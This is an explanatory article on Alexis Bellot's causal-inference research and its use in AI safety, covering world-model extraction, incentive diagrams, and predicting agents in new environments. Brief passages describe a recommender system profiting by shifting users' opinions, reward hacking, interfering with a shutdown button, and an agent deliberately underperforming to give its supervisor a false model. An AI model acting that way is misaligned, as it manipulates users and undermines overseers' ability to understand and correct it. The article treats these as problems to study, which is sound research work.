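# Alexis Bellot's causal research on world models and goal-directedness in AI agents

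## Who is Alexis Bellot, and why does he think AI safety needs causal reasoning?

Alexis Bellot is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He works on causal inference, the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to establish from data what causes what, and applies it to the safety of AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. In his recent research, he studies what an outside observer can tell from an agent's behaviour about whether it has learned a model of its surroundings, what it will do in untested settings, and whether it uses its full abilities on a given task. He does most of this work with his Google DeepMind colleagues Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt.

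Bellot came to AI safety from medical statistics. According to his CV, he studied mathematics at Imperial College London and applied statistics at Oxford, then took a PhD in applied mathematics at Cambridge under Mihaela van der Schaar, on a scholarship from the Alan Turing Institute. His doctoral research was on machine learning for healthcare. He worked with clinicians on predicting low blood sugar in hospital patients and one-year mortality in colorectal cancer, and in a 2020 paper he and his colleagues found that logistic regression, a much older and simpler technique, predicted patient mortality about as well as machine learning did. From June 2021 to May 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia University with Elias Bareinboim, working on the foundations of causal inference. He joined Google DeepMind in May 2022, and his homepage still lists him there. In July 2025 he gave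 a talk as a DeepMind researcher, titled *From Causal Models to AI Safety Guarantees*, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML.

### Seeing and doing

A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a falling needle is a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down won't cause it. Low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. Pressure is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables, which can make them move together even when neither affects the other.

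A structural causal model, a formalism from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expresses this as a set of equations for how other variables and unobserved factors determine each variable. The version in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) has four parts: the unobserved factors, the variables of interest, one function for each of those variables, and a probability distribution over the unobserved factors. The barometer example has three functions: pressure depends only on unobserved factors, the needle depends on pressure, and rain depends on pressure and some luck.

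Suppose that pressure is low on three days in ten, that the needle always follows it, and that rain falls on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Someone who sees a low needle should put the chance of rain at 80%. An intervention, unlike an observation, sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, an intervention on the needle replaces the needle's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pressure is still low on only three days in ten, so the chance of rain after someone pushes the needle down is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%, the same as on a day picked at random.

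A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the same case had something been different. For example, if pressure was low yesterday and it rained, would it have rained had the pressure been high? To answer, one works out what the rain implies about yesterday's unobserved factors, changes the pressure in the model, and recomputes the weather with those factors held fixed. The percentages above only narrow the probability that it would still have rained to between 0 and 12.5%. It is zero if no day would be wet under both pressures, and 12.5% (10 divided by 80) if every day that would be wet under high pressure would also be wet under low pressure. Working out the range that is consistent with the data is called partial identification, and Bellot later used it on AI agents.

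### Two early methods

A conditional independence test checks whether two variables are still related once others are accounted for. For example, it can test whether barometer readings carry any information about rain once air pressure is accounted for. Such tests are hard when there are hundreds of possible confounders and few observations, as in genetics. In *Conditional Independence Testing using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Bellot and van der Schaar (2019) proposed a test that uses a pair of neural networks trained against each other.

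One network, the generator, takes the real values of the confounders (Z) and random noise, and produces artificial values of one of the two variables (X). A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell these values from real ones, and training adjusts the generator to make this harder. After training, the artificial X has roughly the right relation to Z but no link to the other variable (Y) beyond what Z explains, because the generator never had Y as an input. The researcher then generates many artificial datasets and measures how strongly X and Y are associated in each of them and in the real data. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the association is at least as strong as in the real data. If that share is very small, X and Y probably have a connection that Z does not explain. Bellot and van der Schaar added a third network, which pushes the artificial values to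 differ from the observed ones as much as the relation to Z permits, so that a real connection is easier to detect.

Bellot and van der Schaar tried the test on 474 cancer cell lines, described by 466 genetic mutations, to find which mutations affect the response to the drug PLX4720. An earlier regression analysis had ranked mutations in the gene FLT3 fifth in importance, and a rival independence test gave them a p-value of 0.017. The new test gave 0.521, which is no evidence of a direct link, and they cite a separate genetic study that found none either. The agreement is encouraging but far from proof, because the true answer isn't known for real data of this kind.

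The test's weak point is its assumption that the generator, a network, can learn almost perfectly how X depends on Z. Every test has to assume something, because none can keep false alarms rare for every possible distribution and still detect real connections. But Shi, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Double Generative Adversarial Networks for Conditional Independence Testing* that this assumption is too strong. For the error in the guarantee to vanish, the network's approximation error has to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of observations, which is generally impossible. They proved that this can't be achieved even in the very easy case where X is a linear function of Z plus noise and the statistician knows this beforehand. The test may then report connections that do not exist. Their alternative trains one generator for X and another for Y, and combines them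 so that each can learn at a much slower rate. The criticism removes the guarantee that Bellot and van der Schaar offered, but it does not show that their cancer result is wrong.

Bellot's other early method addresses a counterfactual. When one country or state adopts a policy, what would have happened there without it? The standard technique, synthetic control, builds a stand-in from places that did not adopt the policy, as a weighted average that matches the adopter's history before the change. It needs every series to have measurements at the same dates, and it keeps the weights fixed over time. Bellot and van der Schaar (2021), in *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time*, removed both restrictions:

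1. They draw a smooth curve through each series, so that gaps and mismatched dates no longer matter.
2. They train a neural network to express the adopter's rate of change at each moment in terms of its own current state and the rates of change of the comparison series. Only data from before the policy go into the training, and a penalty drives the influence of most comparison series to zero, which leaves a short list that a reader can inspect.
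3. They run the resulting equation forward past the date of the policy. The gap between this projected path and the real one is the estimated effect.

Bellot and van der Schaar applied the method to Spain's adoption of the euro, using yearly figures from 1980 to 2010 and fifteen countries outside the eurozone for comparison. It projected that Spain would have had a positive current account balance had it kept its own currency, while the original synthetic control method projected a balance of about zero. The new method also matched Spain's record before the euro far more closely, with an error of 0.0003 against 0.0339. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a flexible network can fit nineteen yearly figures closely and still be wrong about later years. Bellot and van der Schaar also note that their non-linear estimates will typically be biased. Their simulation of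 a chaotic system is a better check, because the true path without the intervention is available. The new method had a small advantage there, with an error of 0.049 against 0.055 when 70% of the observations were missing. It also relies on the usual conditions of synthetic control, above all that the policy must not affect the comparison countries.

Both methods let researchers draw conclusions about experiments that nobody ran, and those conclusions are only as reliable as an assumption that can't be fully tested with the data. The same is true of Bellot's argument about AI.

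### Twelve arguments for causality in AI safety

On 11 April 2025, Bellot published a post on the forum LessWrong, *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety*, because he thought people working on AI safety had heard few convincing arguments for causal research. He lists twelve arguments, some from colleagues and some from his own work, which fall into about four groups.

Three concern what an AI system knows. Recorded data will never contain the result of every possible experiment, so a system can come to predict an untried experiment only if its data and assumptions logically allow it. Causal theory has methods for deciding whether they do, and sometimes they don't. Bellot also proposes using causal models to describe an agent's world model, its predictive model of the environment. He points to theoretical work, including a theorem by Richens and Everitt, suggesting that agents which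 succeed across many environments behave as if they had one. A belief then becomes a question that can be answered using the model. To believe that age should not matter for success in a job is, roughly, to accept the counterfactual that the assessment would have been the same had this applicant's age been different. To believe that exercise improves health is to accept that an intervention, assigning people to gym sessions whatever they would have chosen themselves, makes them healthier. Recovering the model is difficult because the system does not display it.

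Three more concern new environments. A system that behaves well in testing may behave badly elsewhere. Bellot suggests making "elsewhere" precise by describing a new environment in terms of which causal mechanisms have changed. The problem then becomes one of transportability, the study of when a causal conclusion from one environment holds in another. Researchers may then be able to calculate a worst case for the system's performance or rule out some of the actions it might take. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt put determining an agent's behaviour in new environments first among their goals. The same reasoning might help with proxies. Developers often train a system on something measurable that usually goes along with what they value, and knowing why the two go together could help them predict where they will diverge.

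Corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), deception and harm are hard to define formally. Bellot thinks causal language can supply the mathematics, as it already has for some notions of fairness and harm. He makes a similar case for human agency. If a doctor approves whatever a diagnostic system proposes, it is unclear how far the doctor's decision still causes the treatment. One formal account counts a decision as a cause when it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Such a definition could help measure how much control people are losing.

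The remaining four are closer to daily practice. Good explanations of behaviour point to its causes. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI models, want to find the internal representations that drive a model's output. They can test a representation by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. People who evaluate models could use randomised experiments, as medical researchers do. And when an AI system proposes a plan, estimating the plan's likely effects is easier than finding the best plan, so an independent causal estimate could be used to check it.

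Bellot writes that it is unclear whether causal notions will fit every feature of AI systems that matters for safety, and he calls causality "one promising candidate" for a formal theory of AI behaviour. On proxies, he says only that causal tools could conceivably formalise some versions of the problem. His arguments differ a good deal in strength. Theorems support the one about world models, and those about experiments and plans draw on well-developed statistical methods, but the ideas about proxies and human agency are proposals that still need to be worked out.

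### What an agent gains from influencing

The analysis of incentives is the most developed example of a causal definition in AI safety. Everitt, Carey, Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg gave it its standard form in 2021, before Bellot joined DeepMind.

The analysis starts from a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some points in the diagram are decisions, where the agent chooses, and others are utilities, which are quantities that the agent's training rewards. The rest are ordinary variables. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The choice also affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. A user whom the posts have made angrier or more extreme may be easier to predict, and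 so may bring the system more reward.

Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual to define when a system would gain from changing the user's opinions. Take an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent the most utility possible. Suppose the agent chose different posts, but the change could affect clicks only through the user's opinions, while every other route carried the effects of the original choice. If, for every optimal policy, some such change would alter the expected number of clicks, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on the opinions, so changing them is a way to earn reward.

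They then prove that the diagram alone shows where such incentives are possible. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. Without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers behind the arrows. A path makes an incentive possible, but whether there is one depends on those numbers. In the barometer example, an agent that is rewarded for a high needle reading and can reach the needle has a path from its decision through the needle to its reward, but an agent rewarded for staying dry does not, because the needle doesn't affect the rain.

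For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the path by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of the real ones. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but still gains by choosing interesting posts. They propose training the model on posts offered one at a time, because the remedy works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the posts had any influence.

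Bellot builds on this theory as a colleague of the researchers who developed it. In his 2025 post, he cites it as an example of a causal definition and thanks Richens and Everitt for discussions. The Causal Incentives Working Group, a network of researchers around Everitt, developed much of the theory and introduced its programme in a series of posts in 2023. Bellot appears in the acknowledgements of those posts but is not one of their authors. He is also not among the thirteen members whom Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, listed at a tutorial that July.

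### Doubts about the approach

Everitt and colleagues, who built the framework, raise several of the doubts themselves. They point out that someone has to know the causal structure before drawing the diagram, that the diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that it handles causal relations that change over time poorly. They add that designers often do know the structure, because they chose the agent's inputs and objective. That is a fair response for a recommender with a few components, but it is less reassuring for a general-purpose agent working on the open internet.

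A sceptic could also object that almost any system worth deploying will have a path from its decisions through something delicate to its reward, so a test for such paths will flag nearly everything. Developers would then need to know how their particular agent responds to its incentives, which the diagram does not show. One reply is that nobody needs to remove every incentive. It would be enough to show, for a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive to interfere or why no realistic design can do so. With a proof of impossibility, researchers would at least know to look elsewhere.

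The analysis can also miss side effects, where an agent changes a variable without gaining from the change. And two agents that respond to each other may create incentives that a diagram with a single decision does not capture. To address these gaps, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines impact incentives, which cover side effects as well as means to an end, and members of the working group have extended the diagrams to games with several agents. Carey says the thesis is conceptual and theoretical and contains no experiments on actual AI systems.

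The most basic doubt is whether AI needs causal models at all. Carey and colleagues raised this question with their audience in 2023, noting that causal models are hard to learn and that the best systems did not seem to need them. They also gave an argument in favor of causal models, which is that a new environment usually changes only a few causal mechanisms, so a system that represents those mechanisms separately should adapt more easily. They then presented Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that adapts well enough must have learned a causal model, whether or not its designers built one in. If that is right, the success of systems with no explicit causal model is not evidence that they haven't learned one, and it becomes more important to find out what they have learned.

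Google DeepMind's own safety work has moved in that direction. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described their team's causal research as a long-running effort to understand incentives and use that understanding to design safe systems. It included algorithms that detect which parts of a system count as agents. The team's three "big bets" were in other areas: better human oversight, testing for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) gave the causal work a different aim, which was to explore how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They cite a proof that generally competent agents must learn world models, and tests of goal-directedness in language models. Bellot worked on both. They hope to develop the two into a general theory of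 "behavioural interpretability" and into practical tools, which did not yet exist in July 2026.

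## Must a capable agent have learned a model of its environment?

Engineers build some AI agents around an explicit world model. Such an agent predicts where each available action would lead, compares the predictions and picks an action. Other agents are "model-free": training pushes them directly towards actions that succeed, and no part of the system is designed to make predictions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, because the world is its own best model. Model-free agents have since done well on a wide range of tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that under certain conditions such an agent has learned a world model anyway. If it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone how the environment responds to its actions.

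Bellot is listed as an author on only some versions of the paper. The ICML conference proceedings list Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), both in the entry for the paper and in its byline. The conference poster and the later preprint add Bellot as a fourth author. David Abel also includes Bellot when he cites the paper under a newer title, *General Agents Contain World Models*.

### What the theorem assumes

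The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions available. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and some sequence of actions connects any state to any other. The agent is deterministic, meaning that the same history and the same goal always produce the same action. A world model is a list of estimates of P, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

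A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It may also allow alternatives. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer and reports the fault. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals it must achieve in order. The failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

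For an agent that meets this standard on every goal of depth n or less, an observer can estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.3 and a goal depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent is optimal and about 0.092 if δ = 0.5. Even a very unreliable agent must have learned a lot if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.99, the limit is again about 0.065 at a depth of 10,001. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, however, the bound at depth 101 allows even an optimal agent an error of about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can therefore be very capable in this sense without having learned how likely a rare event is.

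### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimates. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3, and that an observer who doesn't know this number wants to learn it from the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take action A first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times
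- take action B first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than k times

The agent has unlimited time to return to the room between presses, and it can't influence how often the door opens. It can improve its chances only by picking the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k. The chance of at most two openings in ten presses is 38%, so at k = 2 an optimal agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so at k = 3 it switches to the first alternative. From this switch, the observer can estimate that the probability is about 0.3 and infer that it lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses, the agent would switch at k = 30, and the range would narrow to about 0.296 to 0.306.

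An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is half as likely as the other, so in the ten-press example it could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4. It could not switch at k = 1, where the first alternative has a 15% chance and the second 85%. This leeway becomes smaller relative to the number of presses as that number grows, so the error still shrinks.

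A goal with ten presses has depth 21. Each press involves two sub-goals. The first is to be in the room and press the button, and the second is to get the specified result. The opening action adds one more. The 2 in the error bound comes from the two sub-goals per press, and the depth of 101 in the earlier example corresponds to 50 presses.

The repetition matters because it lets the observer compare the unknown probability with a threshold and move the threshold. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goal concerns only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities, even if it is optimal. To choose between two doors, such an agent only has to have learned which is more likely to lead to the target room. It should choose the left door whether the chances for left and right are 90% and 10% or 31% and 30%, and if the doors are equally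 good, it can choose either. Its policy is therefore compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

Older theorems also connected behaviour with models, but more weakly. Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, some set of beliefs and preferences would explain them. Those beliefs may be false, and it may be possible to fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 counts a policy as a model of the environment even if it prescribes the same action in every state. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, and they assume only that the agent is competent, which people can measure.

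### An experiment with agents that already had models

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each agent, they estimated the greatest goal depth at which it fell short of the best possible chance of success by no more than 4% on average. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, so the error was about half as large for agents that could handle goals four times as deep.

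This happened even though agents at every level of training failed some goals completely. The theorem does not cover such agents, because it assumes a minimum standard of performance on every goal. The experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in a small environment.

The experiment is weak evidence about model-free agents, however, because every agent in it was model-based. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them. The procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment does show that an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It does not show whether the procedure would also recover one from an agent without an explicit model.

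The errors also appear to come from the agents' own models. For the agents with the most data, increasing the depth of the questions from 10 to 50 cut the average error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it to 600 only cut the error to 0.031. More data helped much more, reducing the error at depth 600 from 0.155 with 500 steps to 0.031 with 10,000. That is a fivefold improvement from twenty times the data. The error in estimating a frequency normally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, which here would be a factor of about 4.5.

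### New environments require more knowledge than new goals

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved an earlier theorem about agents that adapt when the environment changes. They describe these changes as interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant. If an agent has a good policy for each of a large set of interventions, and for mixtures in which one of several happens at random, an observer can recover which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect the agent's utility. This holds for almost all the decision problems they study. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable never changes the expected utility.

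The method resembles the one with the button. The observer varies the mix of two interventions and notes where the agent's best decision changes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the inferred probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions.

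Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. The barometer shows why. Suppose an agent reads the air pressure and the barometer's needle at every step but can't affect either. To plan for any goal, it only has to predict the next pair of readings from the current pair and its own action. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, because nearly all such predictions are compatible with both. But if someone glues the needle in place, an agent that thinks the needle moves the pressure will wrongly expect the pressure to stop changing too. The model needed for new goals still contains some causal information, since it covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but Richens and colleagues leave open how much.

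The 2024 theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it covers an image classifier but not a robot that moves things around. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and gave an algorithm that elicits causal knowledge by querying optimal policies. Under certain conditions, a single adaptable agent is enough to reveal the whole causal model, which an observer can then use to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

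### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem about goals originally excluded agents that randomise and environments that an agent can only partly observe. Cifuentes (2026) extended it to both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that randomise, he requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin. Exactly one of them will come true, so it would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer checks which first action is more probable, and the estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.4 and 50 tries, his formula gives a maximum error of about 0.17, compared with 0.084 for a deterministic agent.

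The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof hardly require an agent to find its way around. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will keep returning to the room and pressing the button, and will do as well as any other. It needs knowledge only for the first step, when it chooses an alternative. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If they referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the probabilities in a world where everything looks the same. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if there were a penalty for taking too long. He has shown that the original proof did not depend on full observation, but it remains uncertain what an agent with limited senses must know to achieve goals it can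 recognise.

Cifuentes also simplified the questions. In the original procedure, the two alternatives for ten presses cover 1,024 sequences of results. He compares only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, much like the simplified procedure in the experiment. If P = 0.3, the chance of one success is 30%, of three failures in a row 34%, and of four failures in a row 24%. An optimal agent would therefore prefer three failures to one success, but one success to four failures, and these two choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents, the error from these questions also shrinks faster with more tries than the original bound guarantees.

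### Would a capable agent be good at these goals?

A sceptic could object that the theorem's assumption nearly contains its conclusion. Asking an agent to bet on how often a door will open is close to asking it for the probability, so an agent that always bets well must have that information. The proof does make the theorem less surprising, but the theorem still establishes that the information must be there whatever the agent's design and training. However, people don't deploy robots to press a button fifty times and bet on the count, and an agent might be excellent at everything people want from it and poor at this. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals in the theorem, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work as well. They have not identified a set that resembles what people ask of agents.

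*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that the recovery can fail when an agent falls below the standard on some goals. One can then construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour still looks competent, and nobody could tell it from the true model by observing the policy. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse well but has never had to use the basement may behave the same way whatever is true of the basement. General agents are typically close to optimal only in certain places, such as bottlenecks on the way to many goals. The paper proposes certifying a recovered model piece by piece, for the transitions where the agent is good enough.

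The agent's ability to pursue many goals also matters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer learns about the environment from an optimal policy for a single reward. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment, the gain is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or less than half a bit per state-action pair. A thermostat or a chess engine could be perfect at its one task and still reveal little about the rest of its environment.

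### Containing a model and using one

If an observer can compute the probabilities from a policy, the policy contains them in the way a railway timetable contains information about the distances between stations. A driver can follow the timetable without ever working out a distance. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. In the proceedings version, Richens, Everitt and Abel wrote that general agents "are world models". The new title and the later wording, that the policy contains all the information needed to simulate the environment, fit the proof better.

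Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since learning a model is unavoidable, and that it favours building explicit models, which have benefits such as easier planning and interpretation. But one could equally conclude that engineers need not build a model, because training on enough varied goals will produce one. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) takes a middle position, holding that learning a policy need not involve explicit modelling, but that acting effectively often requires an agent to capture the relevant parts of its environment implicitly. On this reading, the choice between explicit and implicit models is largely practical, and the theorem does not settle it. Zhu also notes that "world model" is an ambiguous term, as people use it for video generators and simulators as well as for predictors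 of the next state.

It does imply a limit on what any agent can do. If an environment is too complex, or the data too few, for anyone to feasibly learn how it works, no training method can guarantee good performance on long sequences of goals. An agent in such an environment would have to learn as it goes, only as fast as it can interact with the world.

### Checking plans with an extracted model

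Several proposals for safer AI rely on an accurate model of the environment. A supervisor could use one to simulate an agent's plan before letting the agent act. But agents may come to work in domains that their supervisors can't model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. In the plain-language summary of *General agents need world models*, they describe using it to debug the agent's behaviour even in environments that people don't fully understand. The extracted model should improve as the agent gets better at long tasks. They expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) to become important in those tasks.

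The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it could work even if a company keeps the internals of its system private. Interpretability researchers usually look for world models in a network's internal activity instead. Their methods may succeed where this one fails, for example with an agent that has learned its environment well but makes planning mistakes.

Scale is an obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, each with its own series of questions, and somebody has to list the states first. No one could do this for the open internet, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. The weakness with rare events is more worrying for safety, because the agent may have had little need to learn about the outcome a supervisor most wants to foresee. The guarantee also depends on the agent pursuing whatever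 goal it receives. If it deliberately did badly on some questions, the supervisor could end up with a false model.

A supervisor may also want to know what the agent believes, including where it is wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this purpose, in which the agent only has to be nearly optimal according to its own model of the environment, even if that model is inaccurate. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, with the same bound on the error. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, so it can't be used as evidence that the agent has one.

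## How far does an agent's behaviour in one setting predict its behaviour in another?

To extract a world model from an agent, an observer has to give it a long series of specially designed goals. More often, the observer only has records of what the agent did in one environment and what happened next, and wants to predict what it will do in another. Before studying this question, Bellot worked on its statistical counterpart, how to predict the effect of an action that nobody has tried.

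### Bounds on an untried intervention

Suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients took a drug and three quarters of those recovered, so that 30% of all patients both took the drug and recovered. How many would recover if everyone took it? The answer is at least 30%, because those patients would recover as before. It is at most 90%, which would require all of the other 60% to recover as well. This is partial identification in its simplest form. Charles Manski and James Robins derived the general rule around 1990. If P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y after an intervention that sets X to x, then

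P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

These "natural bounds" hold whatever the confounders are. More records of the same kind would not narrow them, because such records don't show how the people who did not take the drug would have fared on it.

Narrower bounds require assumptions about what causes what. Researchers usually express these in a causal diagram, but they seldom know which diagram is right. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (Bellot, 2023) uses the data to narrow down the possible diagrams. Only some diagrams are compatible with which variables are independent of each other once others are accounted for. Those diagrams form a Markov equivalence class, and Bellot's algorithm gives bounds that hold for all of them. The main assumption is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the diagram rather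 than two effects that happen to cancel out. An independence may show, for example, that one of several simultaneous interventions can't affect the outcome. The algorithm can then ignore that intervention, so more of the recorded cases become relevant.

Bellot applied the algorithm to a well-known dataset on signalling proteins in cells. It gives a probability of 11.2% to 31.2% that three other proteins would all be highly active if an intervention kept the protein PKC at low activity, and 2.1% to 8.6% that all three would have low activity. The network that biologists generally accept gives 18.6% and 4.4%. Both fall within the ranges, but this is a weak test because they should do so if that network is one of the compatible diagrams. The ranges also ignore sampling error, and nobody has shown that they are the narrowest possible.

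Public policies rarely make everyone do the same thing. Bellot and Chiappa (2024), in *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding*, bound the average outcome of a policy that only changes how often people do something, or makes it depend on their circumstances. They assume that researchers know the causal diagram, including which variables share an unobserved cause, but not the strength of any effect. In one example, they used survey data on obesity from Colombia, Peru and Mexico to study a hypothetical campaign that raises the share of people who rarely eat high-calorie food from 12% to 50%, and the share who exercise regularly from 5% to 50%. Diet and weight share an unobserved cause, so they calculated ranges rather than a single answer for campaigns of different strengths. The average body mass index, 29.3 in the survey, should fall as more people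 adopt the healthier habits, but substantial uncertainty remains. Knowing the diagram helps, but the width of a range depends mainly on the data, especially on how often people already did what the policy would have them do.

### Carrying results over to a new environment

Transportability problems add a second difficulty because the data come from a different environment. In *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments*, Bellot, Malek and Chiappa (2023) study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, sees a reward and tries to earn as much as possible. The agent also has data from related environments and a diagram marking the causal mechanisms that may differ between those environments and its own. The agent assumes that all unmarked mechanisms are the same.

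One example is a trial of a blood pressure treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The low dose works for every older patient and no younger one, while the high dose works for half of each group. In the historical data, 60% of patients are older, so the low dose has an average result of 0.6 and the high dose 0.5. If only 40% of the patients in the new trial are older, the low dose will average 0.4 and the high dose will still average 0.5. An agent that copied the historical ranking would pick the wrong dose. The effects within each age group do carry over, so an agent that knows that only the ages differ can reweight them to match the new mix of ages.

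The agent in the paper keeps track of all the causal models that fit its information. In each round it draws one at random according to its probability, takes the best action in that model and updates the probabilities. Bellot, Malek and Chiappa prove that its expected total loss over T rounds, compared with always taking the best action, is at most proportional to √(H × T). H is the entropy of the best action given the old data, a measure of how uncertain the agent still is about which action is best. It is zero if those data already identify the best action. If there are two possible doses and the old data make one of them 90% likely to be the best, the limit is about 30% lower than with no data. The guarantee depends on a correct diagram, and the method covers only observed variables with a limited number of values.

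Sometimes the data and the diagram don't determine the answer. If nobody knew the ages of the new patients, the low dose could average anything from 0 to 1, while the high dose would still average 0.5. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim call the task of finding such ranges partial transportability. It can be used to bound a classifier's error in an unseen environment, given data from other environments and a diagram of what may have changed. Such bounds matter because a classifier with the lowest error on the existing data may have an arbitrarily large error elsewhere, as they show with a constructed example.

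### From the environment to the agent's beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot and colleagues use these tools to study an agent's beliefs. They assume that the agent's behaviour fits some world model, an assumption supported by the theorems in the previous section, and they represent that model as a structural causal model. They make no claim about how the agent works inside. A belief is any probability that follows from the model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will succeed. They also assume that the agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility under its own model, and that observers can see how much utility each decision led to.

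An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct there. This may be a reasonable assumption for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. But observers still can't be sure what the agent expects elsewhere, because many causal models make the same predictions for one environment and different predictions for others. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if observers can rule out at least one decision because some other decision is better under every world model that fits their data. It is strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

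### Two models that favour opposite treatments

In the paper's main example, an AI agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A good result has utility 1 and a bad one has utility 0. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The agent is grounded, so it has correctly learned that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Its developers are considering using it for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps Z at 1, and want to predict which treatment it would choose for them.

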